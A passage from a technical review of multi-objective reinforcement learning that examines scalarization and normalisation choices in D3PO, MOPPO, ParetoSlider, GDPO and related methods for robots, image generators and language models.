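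The evidence that other methods collapsed on the humanoid is weaker than it looks. Three baselines have a sparsity of 0.00, but sparsity is given in units of 10,000. D3PO's value of 0.003 represents a mean gap of about 30, and it would also appear as 0.00 if rounded to two decimals. The plotted fronts are better evidence, because the authors report that some baselines found only one or two Pareto-optimal solutions on the ant and the humanoid.

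### Early, middle and late weighting

For the ablations, Ambadkar and colleagues trained each variant for 1.5 million steps with five seeds. The early variant kept the diversity penalty, and the late variant with this penalty is the full D3PO method. The table shows hypervolume in units of $10^5$.

| Robot, two rewards each | Early | Normalise-then-sum | Late | Late, no diversity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
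| Humanoid | 1.50 ± 0.17 | 2.67 ± 0.11 | 3.76 ± 0.11 | 2.32 ± 0.05 |
| Hopper | 1.23 ± 0.03 | 1.25 ± 0.16 | 1.30 ± 0.03 | 1.22 ± 0.06 |
| Ant | 1.53 ± 0.11 | 1.60 ± 0.19 | 1.91 ± 0.18 | 1.86 ± 0.07 |

On every robot, average hypervolume is lowest with early scalarization, higher with normalise-then-sum, and highest with late scalarization. If the ± values are standard deviations across seeds, the improvement from normalise-then-sum to late is clear on the humanoid and probably real on the ant, but the hopper's difference of 0.05 is well within the variation between seeds.

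The ant ablation also stopped long before training had levelled off. With the full five million steps, D3PO's hypervolume on the ant rose from 1.91 to 2.88. The ablation may therefore partly show which variant learns faster, and the slower ones might have caught up with more training.

Late weighting does not prevent collapse by itself. On the humanoid, the late variant collapsed to a single solution without the diversity penalty, and the early variant collapsed even with it. Normalise-then-sum did not collapse, and its hypervolume was 2.67, compared with 2.32 for late weighting without the penalty. Assuming normalise-then-sum kept the penalty, as the early variant did, late weighting was not necessary to avoid collapse.

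On the ant, removing the penalty lowered the score by only 0.05, so most of the gain over early scalarization remained. But on the hopper, late weighting without the penalty scored no better than early weighting with it. Ambadkar and colleagues did not test early or normalise-then-sum scalarization without the penalty, so the ablation cannot show whether the order and the penalty reinforce each other.

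On the humanoid, the robot with the largest overall gain, normalisation contributed at least as much as the subsequent change to late scalarization. Moving from early scalarization to normalise-then-sum raised hypervolume by 1.17 and expected utility by 114, and moving from there to late scalarization raised them by a further 1.09 and 110. Ambadkar and colleagues claim instead that the second step gives a substantially larger gain, particularly on the humanoid, and they take this as confirmation that separate clipping is the main mechanism and normalisation a secondary one. Their claim holds for both measures on the ant, but only for hypervolume on the hopper.

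### Higher returns or wider coverage?

A larger hypervolume could mean that the policy covers more trade-offs, or that it performs every behaviour better. We can compare the two explanations using a hypothetical policy that ignores its preference vector and always earns the same return $e$ on both rewards. Its expected utility is $e$, and since the reference point is (−100, −100), its hypervolume is $(e + 100)^2$. The table compares this hypervolume with the measured one, again in units of $10^5$.

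| Robot | Variant | Expected utility | Measured hypervolume | Hypervolume of one balanced policy with the same utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Early | 287 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Humanoid | Normalise-then-sum | 401 | 2.67 | 2.51 |
| Humanoid | Late | 511 | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| Ant | Early | 271 | 1.53 | 1.38 |
| Ant | Normalise-then-sum | 275 | 1.60 | 1.41 |
| Ant | Late | 314 | 1.91 | 1.71 |

On the humanoid, a single policy that earned 511 on both rewards would almost match D3PO on both measures. Most of the increase from 1.50 to 3.76 could therefore come from higher returns, without any widening of the front. However, a well-spread front can have the same two values, so this does not show that D3PO collapsed. On the ant, the measured hypervolume is 11–14% above the single-policy value under all three orders, which is consistent with fronts that have the same shape and differ only in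 how far out they lie.

The collapsed runs on the humanoid support the same conclusion. Their hypervolume and expected utility imply that the early variant earned about 287 on each reward. Late weighting without the penalty earned roughly 383 on each, give or take 50, if the test preferences were balanced on average. Both policies had collapsed to a single behaviour, but the late-weighted one did better on both rewards. An energy penalty alone cannot produce a positive return, so both rewards presumably include a bonus for staying upright, and a robot that falls less often would earn more on both.

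This pattern fits the idea that late weighting stabilises PPO by pulling probability ratios back towards the clip range. It gives less support to the paper's explanation that early scalarization cancels the signals needed to find different trade-offs.

Late weighting also had worse sparsity than early weighting on two robots. The mean gap between neighbouring solutions was 8 with early weighting and 26 with late weighting on the hopper, and 180 and 660 on the ant. A larger front explains only a little of this. If the ant's front had kept its shape, the 25% gain in hypervolume would have widened the gaps by about 12%, but they more than tripled. The front may have become longer, which would be an improvement, or it may contain fewer distinct solutions. The gaps also varied widely across seeds, with a spread of 400 for the late variant on the ant.

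### What changed between the variants

The ablation isolates the effect of separate clipping only if the late runs normalised each advantage separately, as the normalise-then-sum runs did. Ambadkar and colleagues define late weighting with raw advantages, but their list of settings includes normalised advantages, observations and rewards. If the late runs used raw advantages, switching from normalise-then-sum to late weighting also removed the normalisation.

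The normalised rewards add to the uncertainty. If the code rescaled each reward separately before computing advantages, even the early variant worked with rewards on similar scales, so its disadvantage would have little to do with the raw units.

Ambadkar and colleagues created the early variant by multiplying the stored advantages by the preference weights, which appears to leave the critic unchanged. They conclude from its poor results that learning accurate unweighted returns is necessary. But if the critic learned unweighted returns in every variant, the comparison cannot support this conclusion.

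Training with one gradient step per batch could expose unintended differences in the code. In that setting, late and normalise-then-sum scalarization are identical if they use the same advantages, so any remaining gap in performance would come from something other than separate clipping.

The size of the effect may also depend on the PPO settings. If the listed batch size of 512 refers to the whole batch, dividing it into 32 parts leaves 16 samples for each gradient step. Steps based on so few samples are noisy and more likely to push probability ratios out of the clip range, where the two rules differ. Larger batches or fewer passes over the data might reduce the advantage of late weighting.

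The measurements of cancelled advantages and opposing gradients do not establish what causes the gain, because they do not show how often conflicting samples were outside the clip range. If separate clipping is the cause, the gain should be largest on tasks where such samples are common, and it should grow later in training, when the authors observed more conflict. The paper reports neither comparison.

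### MOPPO, an earlier normalise-then-sum method

Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024), in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, introduced MOPPO, which resembles the middle variant in the D3PO ablation. Its critic also predicts each return separately. The training code divides each advantage by a standard deviation, takes the weighted sum and computes one clipped loss:

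$$A = \sum_m w_m\, \frac{\hat{Q}_m - V_m}{\sigma_m},$$

where $\hat{Q}_m$ is the observed return on reward $m$ and $V_m$ is the critic's prediction.

The divisor $\sigma_m$ is a running estimate, computed with PopArt, of how widely the returns on reward $m$ vary. MOPPO uses the same divisor in every state, so the exchange rate between two rewards does not vary across states, though it can still drift as the policy improves. GRPO-style methods instead compute a new divisor for every prompt.

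In a simple treasure-hunting game with a convex front, all of Terekhov and Gulcehre's variants covered the front, apart from a few outliers where one reward had almost no weight. They then tested Minecart, in which an agent collects two kinds of ore and is penalised for using fuel. The best MOPPO variant had a higher hypervolume than envelope Q-learning (132.7 against 104.7) but a lower expected utility (0.27 against 0.34). Terekhov and Gulcehre attribute part of the hypervolume advantage to evaluating randomised policies, because the baselines used deterministic ones.

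The network's structure mattered as much as many changes to the loss. MOPPO's best design for Minecart processes the state once for each reward and blends the results according to the preference weights. A design that multiplies an encoding of the state by an encoding of the preferences reached a hypervolume of only 84.2 on Minecart, but it had the highest average on a robot-arm task with four rewards. D3PO's ablation used one network design, so it does not show whether the benefit of late weighting depends on the design.

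Terekhov and Gulcehre also found that MOPPO needed enough randomness in its actions. With an entropy bonus of 0.001, all 12 configurations they tried on Minecart collapsed. Among the fixed values, 0.01 worked best. To avoid this sensitivity, they set a target entropy for each stage of training and used a bonus that rises when the policy is too predictable and falls when it is too random. Three schedules for the target performed about equally well.

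D3PO's settings use no entropy bonus. In the MOPPO experiments, "collapse" may mean that the agent stopped exploring, which differs from giving every user the same behaviour. But an agent that stops exploring early has little chance to learn several behaviours, so an entropy bonus might have prevented some of the collapse in the D3PO ablation. Ambadkar and colleagues did not compare an entropy bonus with their diversity penalty.

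The main comparison in the D3PO study also omits MOPPO, although that study and the earlier MOPPO study both used Minecart. Their hypervolumes are not comparable, but both studies measured expected utility with a discount factor of 0.99. D3PO reached 0.30, the best MOPPO variant 0.27, and envelope Q-learning 0.34 in the MOPPO study. Training budgets differed, and Terekhov and Gulcehre used the best checkpoint for envelope Q-learning but the final one for their own method. The figures still suggest that D3PO's lead over a normalise-then-sum method on this task would be modest.

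No independent replication of the three-way ablation seems to have been published. However, de las Heras Molins and colleagues built MOPPO into a faster training library for their controllability study. They described a loss that uses weighted advantages but did not mention dividing the advantages by a standard deviation. If read literally, that is early scalarization, so their mixed results do not directly test the original design.

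### Nonlinear rules inside PPO

Ambadkar and colleagues also tried replacing the weighted sum with nonlinear rules that could, in principle, reach non-convex parts of a Pareto front. They report that every attempt made training worse, but they published no scores for these trials.

One rule combined the clipped objectives $L_m$ of the individual rewards as

$$\frac{1}{\tau} \log \sum_m \exp\left(\tau\, w_m L_m\right).$$

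The gradient of this expression multiplies each reward's usual contribution by a share proportional to $\exp(\tau w_m L_m)$. With small $\tau$, the shares were nearly equal and the rule behaved like D3PO. With large $\tau$, one reward received almost all of the gradient and training became unstable. Ambadkar and colleagues found no intermediate value of $\tau$ that worked across their tasks.

The rule is meant to emphasise the worst-performing reward. But each $L_m$ is a quantity to maximise, so the printed formula gives the largest share to the reward with the largest weighted objective. Emphasising the worst reward would require a minus sign in the exponent.

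$L_m$ is also poorly suited to this purpose because, at the start of an update, every probability ratio is 1 and each $L_m$ is an average advantage, which is close to zero however poor the return is. The shares are then equal, so the first step follows the ordinary weighted sum. Smooth Tchebycheff scalarization instead compares the returns themselves with their ideal values. The failed trial is therefore weak evidence against nonlinear rules that act on returns.

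The second rule took its weights from Nash bargaining, a model of how parties divide a gain. It gives reward $m$ a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{V_m - n_m + \delta},$$

where $n_m$ is a very low reference value for that return and $\delta$ is a small constant. A reward close to its reference value receives a large weight. This makes errors in the critic costly. If the true margin above $n_m$ is 10 and the critic underestimates it by 5, the weight doubles, whereas the same error on a margin of 100 raises the weight by only 5%. Limiting the weights reduced the instability, but also removed the property that had motivated the rule.

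A third attempt added a term to each advantage that depended on the gap between the critic's prediction and a better solution found earlier. The gap is the same for every action in a given state, which Ambadkar and colleagues argue biases the policy towards states with high predicted returns. In the basic policy gradient, however, such a term cancels on average, because the probabilities of all actions cannot rise at once. In PPO it can still do harm by adding noise and changing the signs of advantages, which determine what is clipped.

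In general, they argue that PPO's clip range suits advantages with fixed weights. A rule whose weights change with the data also changes the effective size of each step, and clipping the probability ratio does not account for this. The explanation is plausible, but it applies to rules that reweight the losses or advantages during an update, and a nonlinear rule can also be applied earlier, to the rewards.

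### GraphAllocBench: a nonlinear rule before PPO

Jiang and colleagues took this approach in GraphAllocBench, their set of resource-allocation problems. At each step, the agent adds or removes one unit of production for some demand, such as a food bank, which uses or frees limited resources. The environment returns one value per objective. The training code scales each value by the highest seen so far and combines them with smooth Tchebycheff scalarization. PPO then receives a single reward, so its clipping works as usual.

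They also tried ordinary Tchebycheff scalarization and a rule that rewards progress along the preference vector and penalises straying from it. In their experience, the smooth Tchebycheff rule gave the most reliable hypervolume on strongly non-convex fronts, but they published no table comparing the rules.

Their published results compare whole algorithms. Pareto Set Learning had the highest hypervolume on 10 of 16 problems, but the PPO agent led on three of the hardest. The table shows the share of the ideal hypervolume achieved on those three problems.

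| Problem | PPO with smooth Tchebycheff | Next-best method |
|---|---|---|
| 1c: two objectives, non-convex front | 0.28 ± 0.21 | 0.21 ± 0.24 |
| 3a: five objectives, sparse rewards | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.05 |
| 3b: five objectives, non-convex front | 0.30 ± 0.08 | 0.20 ± 0.16 |

Only the lead on 3a is clearly larger than the variation between seeds, but Jiang and colleagues name 1c and 3b, not 3a, as their examples of non-convex fronts. The low scores on 1c and 3b also show that a suitable scalarization rule does not solve the learning problem. On 1c, the agent often devoted resources to an objective without reaching the production level at which it starts to yield reward. Many of its solutions therefore scored zero on that objective and wasted resources that could have improved the other.

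These results are consistent with the convexity proofs. Jiang and colleagues evaluated their policies without randomness, and each run ended in a single allocation, so the fronts could have non-convex regions that no weighted sum selects. Testing how much the nonlinear rule contributes would require training the same PPO agent on 1c and 3b with a weighted sum.

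## Experiments on image and video generators

D3PO's ablation did not show whether separate normalisation or separate clipping helped the simulated robots. Image generators allow a cleaner test of normalisation, because late scalarization and normalise-then-sum scalarization produce the same update under the loss and settings that Golan and colleagues used for ParetoSlider. Any benefit over early scalarization should therefore come from normalising each reward separately.

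### How ParetoSlider trains one model

For every prompt in a batch, the training code goes through six steps:

1. Draw a preference vector $w$. The draw depends only on the prompt and the training step, so processors working in parallel use the same vector.
2. Generate a group of images from the prompt and $w$ with the current model.
3. Score every image with each reward model.
4. Normalise each reward by its own mean and standard deviation in the group, and convert the result into an interpolation weight $q_m$ between 0 and 1.
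5. Compute one DiffusionNFT loss per reward and add the losses with the weights in $w$.
6. Add a penalty for distance from the pretrained model and take a gradient step.

The images in a group share a preference vector because a difference in score could otherwise reflect a different preference instead of a better or worse image. The loss for one image is

$$L = \sum_m w_m L(q_m) + \lambda\, \|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2,$$

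where $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the prediction of the frozen pretrained model. That model does not receive the preference vector, so the penalty pulls the outputs for all preferences towards the same behaviour. Its strength $\lambda$ is 0.01 for images and 0.1 for video.

The pretrained networks have no input for a preference vector $w$, so Golan and colleagues add one. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model, one small network converts $w$ into a vector and adds it to the signal that gives every layer the image's remaining noise level. A second small network produces a correction that each transformer block adds to its image features. Both additions start close to zero, so training begins from the pretrained model's behaviour. Training adjusts only the new networks and LoRA adapters, which are small corrections to the frozen original weight matrices.

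The way the preference vector was fed to the model affected the results even with the same loss. When Golan and colleagues instead turned the vector into extra tokens in front of the text, the images responded less to the weights and collapsed towards the dominant reward. Late scalarization alone therefore does not prevent collapse in image generators, just as it did not on D3PO's humanoid task.

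### Photorealism against sketch

Golan and colleagues compared scalarization rules on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using two rewards. The photorealism reward came from PickScore, a model of human preferences between images, which scored each image against the prompt plus a request for a camera-captured snapshot. The sketch reward combined a classifier's confidence that the image is a sketch with edge measurements, and it favoured sparse, high-contrast lines and penalised background texture.

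Golan and colleagues trained their models for nine epochs at a resolution of 512 × 512, then tested them on 100 prompts, using five preference vectors for ParetoSlider. To check that the models had not merely exploited the training rewards, they used different measures in the evaluation. They measured photorealism with CLIPScore, which rates how well an image matches a text, and sketch style with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL.

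Late, early and smooth Tchebycheff scalarization recovered similar overall fronts. Early scalarization spaced its solutions less evenly, and both early and Tchebycheff scalarization leaned towards photorealism at intermediate weights. The late-scalarization model moved more gradually from photograph to sketch. Golan and colleagues show plots and sample images to support these findings, but report no hypervolumes or spacing measures for the three variants.

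The early model appears to have received the preference vector too, because each ablation changed one design choice and kept the other at its default. Golan and colleagues describe the early variant ambiguously, so it is less clear what else changed. Elsewhere they contrast their method with earlier ones in which the weights enter the normalisation, which suggests that the early variant added the weighted rewards, then normalised the total. If so, the ablation changed both the normalisation and the order of the losses. The equivalence of the losses still points to normalisation as the cause, but the experiment alone does not isolate its effect.

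### A relabelled slider?

A difference in scale between the two rewards could account for all the reported differences between early and late scalarization. Suppose that photorealism scores vary four times as much within a group as sketch scores. Early scalarization then gives photorealism more influence than the stated weight suggests, compared with a sum of rewards that vary equally:

| Stated weight on photorealism | Effective weight on photorealism |
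|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 |

Every effective weight from 0 to 1 is still available, so the front stays the same. But evenly spaced slider settings now cluster towards photorealism, and the middle setting favours it. On this account, early scalarization reaches the same trade-offs at different slider positions. Rescaling the rewards by fixed constants would correct most of this shift.

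The factor of four is hypothetical, and Golan and colleagues do not report how much either reward varied within a group. Raw PickScore values are on a larger scale than those of many other rewards. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the average PickScore of different models ranged from 20.5 to 23.8, and the average CLIPScore from 0.24 to 0.30. But the training code may have rescaled PickScore, and the spread among images for one prompt matters more than the spread between models.

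The models' starting point is another possible explanation. Before the main training, Golan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion for six epochs on PickScore and CLIPScore. PickScore was later used as the photorealism reward, although with a different text, so the model may have started closer to photorealism than to sketch. A variant that learned the sketch style more slowly would still lean towards photorealism after nine epochs, even if it later caught up. The sample images all come from the same epoch, so they don't show whether a variant was learning more slowly or had settled on a different trade-off. Because the models were first trained on CLIPScore, it is also a less independent measure of photorealism in the evaluation.

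Separate normalisation also shrinks the updates when rewards conflict, so the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model has more relative weight in the late variant. This would keep the late model closer to its starting point, so it probably does not explain why that model moved further from photorealism.

### The Tchebycheff variant

Golan and colleagues describe their smooth Tchebycheff variant as a rule for aggregating losses but give no formula. If the rule takes the DiffusionNFT losses as inputs, it compares those losses rather than the rewards' returns. At the start of an update, the model and its older copy make the same predictions, so every reward has the same loss regardless of how the images scored.

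The rule then cannot identify which reward is furthest from its ideal value. With equal ideal values, it only exaggerates the difference between the stated weights. For example, if the shared loss is twice the smoothing parameter $\tau$, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 have the effect of 0.84 and 0.16. The comparison would be weak evidence about Tchebycheff scalarization of expected returns, for the same reason as the failed trial with D3PO.

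Golan and colleagues see the similar fronts as consistent with Panacea, which they cite for the claim that a linear rule can work well in a preference-conditioned model. Nothing in the fronts suggests that the linear rule missed trade-offs. But Panacea's theorem does not strictly apply here, because normalising within each group changes the effective weights.

### How far the ablation reaches

The comparison covers one image model and one pair of rewards, with no repeat training runs reported. The sample images all use the same random seed, which makes them easier to compare but gives only one image per prompt and setting. Chance differences between training runs could produce a lean like the one reported.

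Average scores also cannot show whether a balanced setting blends the styles or alternates between photographs and sketches. The published samples contain blended images, but to show that blending is typical, a study would have to report the distribution of scores for individual images at intermediate weights.

The effect of a slider position also depends on the reward model. When Golan and colleagues replaced the Qwen-based sketch reward with one based on another classifier, SigLIP, the same prompt and weights gave visibly different pictures. They caution that a reward that responds to grey images instead of real sketches would distort the whole trade-off.

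### Models trained for one trade-off each

Golan and colleagues also compared ParetoSlider with complete alternative methods, which tests preference conditioning as well as scalarization. Their fixed-weight baseline consists of five DiffusionNFT models, each trained on one weighted sum of the rewards. Flow-Multi trains one model by favouring images that no other image in the batch dominates. In the prompt-rewriting baseline, a language model writes one version of the prompt for each extreme and one balanced version. The editing baselines include two guidance settings, which strengthen the influence of the text or the source image during generation.

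The hypervolumes below use (0, 0) as the reference point, after each measure is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all methods. For editing, GPT-4o judged both instruction-following and preservation using the VIEScore procedure.

| Method | Photorealism and sketch: hypervolume | Non-dominated points | Editing: hypervolume | Non-dominated points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.870 | 5 of 5 | 0.574 | 5 of 5 |
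| Prompt rewriting | 0.827 | 2 of 3 | 0.459 | 3 of 3 |
| Flow-Multi | 0.683 | 1 of 1 | not tested | not tested |
| Text guidance | not tested | not tested | 0.561 | 3 of 4 |
| Image guidance | not tested | not tested | 0.395 | 1 of 4 |
| Fixed weights | 0.435 | 2 of 5 | 0.516 | 4 of 5 |

On photorealism and sketch, ParetoSlider had twice the hypervolume of the fixed-weight models, which used early scalarization. Early scalarization is unlikely to be the main reason, because in the ablation the early variant with a preference input covered a front similar to the late variant's. Most of the gap seems to come from the preference input or some other difference in training.

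The size of the gap is surprising, because a model dedicated to one trade-off should, given enough training, do at least as well on it as a shared model. Each of the five dedicated models trained for as many epochs as ParetoSlider, so together they used about five times as much training. The shared network may have an advantage because its output changes gradually with the reward weights, which could let it produce intermediate images even where a dedicated model would drift towards the dominant reward. Training fixed-weight models with separately normalised rewards would show how much of the gap remains when both approaches treat the reward scales alike.

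The hypervolume of 0.870 also limits what linear scalarization could have missed. Any Pareto-optimal trade-off that ParetoSlider did not find must lie outside the area its solutions dominate. Only 13% of the measured square lies outside that area, so a large dent in the front is unlikely for these two measures. For editing, the remaining area is 43%, so a missed trade-off is more plausible.

ParetoSlider's other leads are smaller. Prompt rewriting, which needs no training of the image model, came within 0.043 of ParetoSlider on the style task. For editing, text guidance came within 0.013 with one fewer setting, and extra settings can raise hypervolume but never lower it. Golan and colleagues report no uncertainty for these figures. They observe that strong text guidance makes images look saturated and that strong image guidance adds visual artefacts. The two scores may not fully capture these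 flaws.

Golan and colleagues claim that their method consistently dominates all the text-to-image baselines, and they describe the non-dominated counts as reflecting competition between methods. If the counts do compare points across methods, some baseline points remain non-dominated, which contradicts the claim. If each count covers only one method's own points, it cannot show that one method dominates another.

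### Video

For video, Golan and colleagues trained LTX-2, a model with 19 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts. One vision-language model judged eight frames from each clip twice on a scale from 0 to 5, once for photorealism and once for the style of a 3D-animated film. Sample frames show photorealistic, balanced and animated versions from a single model, and clips on the project page move between photorealism and sketch. These examples show that one model can respond to the weights, but Golan and colleagues report no numerical comparison for video, so we can't tell how its trade-offs compare with those of other methods.

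Repeating the scalarization ablation on video would be useful because the two rewards there share a judge and a scale. If early scalarization favours one reward mainly because the units are mismatched, it should do so much less on video. The rewards' spreads could still differ, so the researchers would have to measure them.

### Other methods for several image rewards

Other recent work on image generators mostly aims for one good overall balance between rewards instead of letting users adjust it, but it still has to handle rewards on different scales.

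Zheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in stages, first on three models of image quality and text alignment, and then on two rule-based rewards: GenEval, for placing the right objects in a scene, and OCR, for writing legible text. The final model scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on OCR and 23.80 on PickScore. Training a separate model on each of these three rewards with an earlier algorithm, FlowGRPO, had given scores of 0.95, 0.92 and 23.50 respectively.

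One model could therefore nearly match or exceed three specialists, although the newer algorithm may explain part of its success. These rewards seem to conflict much less than photorealism and sketch do. A study using only such compatible rewards can show whether scale causes problems, but it provides little evidence about how much of a Pareto front a method can cover.

*PromptRL* (2026) tags each training prompt with one reward, so it doesn't add different rewards for the same image. The code normalises scores only among images with the same tag. The paper presents this as removing reward coefficients entirely, but the share of prompts assigned to each reward still acts as a weight. If half of the prompts carry the OCR tag, OCR supplies half of the normalised training signals. When the prompts for different rewards are similar, the average update resembles normalise-then-sum scalarization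 with those shares as weights.

The training code for *PaCo-RL* (2025) scalarizes early by adding the rewards, but it first replaces the score $R$ with $\log(1+R)$ for any reward whose coefficient of variation exceeds a threshold. This keeps one reward from dominating, but it also changes the objective. An improvement from 1 to 2 now adds 0.41 to the reward, while one from 8 to 9 adds only 0.11, so training favours improving poor images over improving good ones. The effect is milder for scores between 0 and 1, which the logarithm compresses only to between 0 and 0.69.

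Several methods normalise each reward before adding them, as Liu and colleagues do in GDPO. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *APE*, use GDPO to train a language model that rewrites prompts for a frozen image generator. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also normalises each reward separately, but it uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch rather than of one prompt's group, which avoids the mismatch between prompts. It also adjusts the rewards to the prompt and vetoes images that exploit the scoring.

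Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) address the order of addition and normalisation most directly in *Multi-GRPO*. They built a dataset of prompts for images with text in a particular colour, with rewards for goals such as accurate text, correct colour and visual quality. Their method normalises each reward before adding them, and they report more stable training and better alignment. The method also generates images in a branching tree to judge the early denoising steps by the average result of several continuations, so a gain for the complete method does not measure the effect of normalisation alone.

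Unlike ParetoSlider, Multi-GRPO builds on a loss that uses PPO's clipped probability ratio at every denoising step, so separate losses could make a difference. An experiment could keep Multi-GRPO's normalised advantages but replace its single clipped loss with one per reward. This would test on images the mechanism that D3PO's ablation left uncertain on robots.

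## Experiments on language models

Developers usually train language models with PPO's clipped probability ratio, so separate normalisation and separate clipping could both affect training. Most published experiments test only separate normalisation. GDPO has a single clipped loss, and Liu and colleagues used one fixed set of weights in each training run. Their results show how reward scaling affects training, but not whether separate losses help or how much of a Pareto front one policy can cover.

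### GDPO on tool calls

Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5-Instruct model to answer requests by calling external tools. The format reward was 1 if the required sections appeared in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the names and parameters of the calls matched a reference solution. They trained on 4,000 examples with four responses per prompt, using settings that an earlier project had chosen for GRPO. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test of tool use.

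| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | none | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO on summed rewards | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | the same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | none | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO on summed rewards | 39.2% | 81.6% |
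| 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures, by a wider margin on the smaller model. But the correctness reward spans six points and the format reward only one, so normalising each reward also gave format more influence. The paper does not include a GRPO run with the correctness reward rescaled to a range of one, which would show how much of the gain comes from that change.

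The run without division learned correctness about as well as GDPO but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability, but the reward scales could also explain it. If four responses are equally correct and two of them have the right format, GRPO's division gives them advantages of about ±1, as large as in any other group. Without the division, the advantages are ±0.5, while differences in correctness alone can produce advantages as large as 4.5, so the format signal is comparatively weak. The result matters in practice because some developers do leave out the division. Liu and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which was trained with outcome rewards, length penalties and a reward for keeping to one language.

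### Mathematics, code and a training failure

In the mathematics experiments, both rewards are 0 or 1, so their ranges don't differ. One is given for a correct final answer and the other for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps with 16 responses per problem. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a competition for advanced school students, and, in brackets, the share of responses over the token limit.

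| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Both methods made responses much shorter but lowered AIME accuracy, GDPO by less. Across the five benchmarks and three models, GDPO had fewer overlong responses in all 15 comparisons but higher accuracy in only ten, five of them with the smallest model. For the two larger models, GDPO's lead over the other method on AIME is under three points, which is less than one problem on a test of 30, and the paper does not report how much the mathematics results vary across training runs.

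On the smallest model, GRPO and GDPO both reached a nearly perfect length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell and then recovered. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness began to fall again and its maximum response length rose sharply. GDPO's correctness kept improving and its maximum response length kept falling. Liu and colleagues call GRPO's decline a partial training collapse, meaning that training deteriorated, not that different preferences produced the same behaviour.

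They attribute the decline to the distinctions that summing loses, but the effective weights could also explain it. If one of 16 responses is over the limit and half are correct, the standard deviation is 0.24 for the length reward and 0.5 for the correctness reward. GDPO then gives length about twice the influence of correctness, whereas GRPO weights them equally. Separate normalisation therefore continues to penalise violations strongly when they are rare, which fits GDPO's better control of length in every comparison.

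The coding experiments used the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four sets of problems. With rewards for passing tests and for short correct programs, GDPO's test pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's at a similar length. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about the same. GDPO's share of overlong responses was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower, and its share of faulty programs was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower.

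### Weights that barely change behaviour

Liu and colleagues also trained separate models with different weights on length. Lowering this weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Violations on AIME clearly increased only at 0.25. The pattern appeared under both GRPO and GDPO, so normalisation is not the cause. It resembles a corner of a Pareto front, where one policy stays optimal over a wide range of weights.

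Redefining the reward had a larger effect than reweighting it. With equal weights, a short wrong answer earned a total of 1, the same as a long correct one. In a second version, only correct responses could earn the length reward, so a short wrong answer earned nothing. For the 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its starting point, and 12.3% of responses exceeded the length limit. GRPO's accuracy rose to 53.3%, with 29.2% over the limit. With the new reward, lowering the length weight also steadily increased the share of responses over the limit.

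The new length reward is the product of the two original rewards, so the total is no longer a weighted sum of correctness and brevity. This change excludes an undesirable compromise that scored the same as a desirable one under the original sum.

### Separate normalisation in other hands

Ye and colleagues applied GDPO to image captioning, with three continuous rewards between 0 and 1. Precision is the share of a caption's claims that are true and refer to something a person could point to in the image. Recall is the share of a reference caption's claims that the new caption covers. The third reward is a language model's rating of clarity, fluency and coherence, and it drops to zero if the caption is much shorter or longer than the reference. In the table, DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how well a caption supports answers to questions, and CapArena measures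 preference in direct comparisons.

| Base model | DCScore, before and after | CaptionQA, before and after | CapArena, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.0, 36.6 | 46.4, 55.4 | −94.0, −65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.3, 50.8 | 70.0, 75.0 | −34.0, −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.0, 53.4 | 74.9, 79.1 | 13.7, 28.5 |

All three measures improved for every model. By contrast, CapRL-3B, an earlier captioning model with the same 3-billion-parameter base, reached 82.6 on CaptionQA, but its captions were three times as long as the base model's and its CapArena score fell to −50.6. Ye and colleagues report that separate normalisation outperformed ordinary GRPO, but the gains in the table could also come from the new rewards and new length rule used in training.

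*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct check, with GDPO as a baseline. On science questions, where correctness and format are scored 0 or 1, GDPO's overall score was 3.5 points above GRPO's on one model, 0.1 above on another and 0.7 below on a third. On tool calls, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3, GDPO raised correct formatting from 64% to 94% and strict accuracy from 28% to 36%. On helpfulness and harmlessness, scored by reward models, the two methods were nearly tied.

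This pattern suggests that separate normalisation helps most when the rewards have very different scales. Liang and colleagues' printed formula for GDPO also rescales the summed advantages within each group instead of across the batch. If their code does the same, the tool-calling gain cannot come from larger advantages for groups with larger differences, because the final rescaling removes them.

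### Mixing policies instead of rewards

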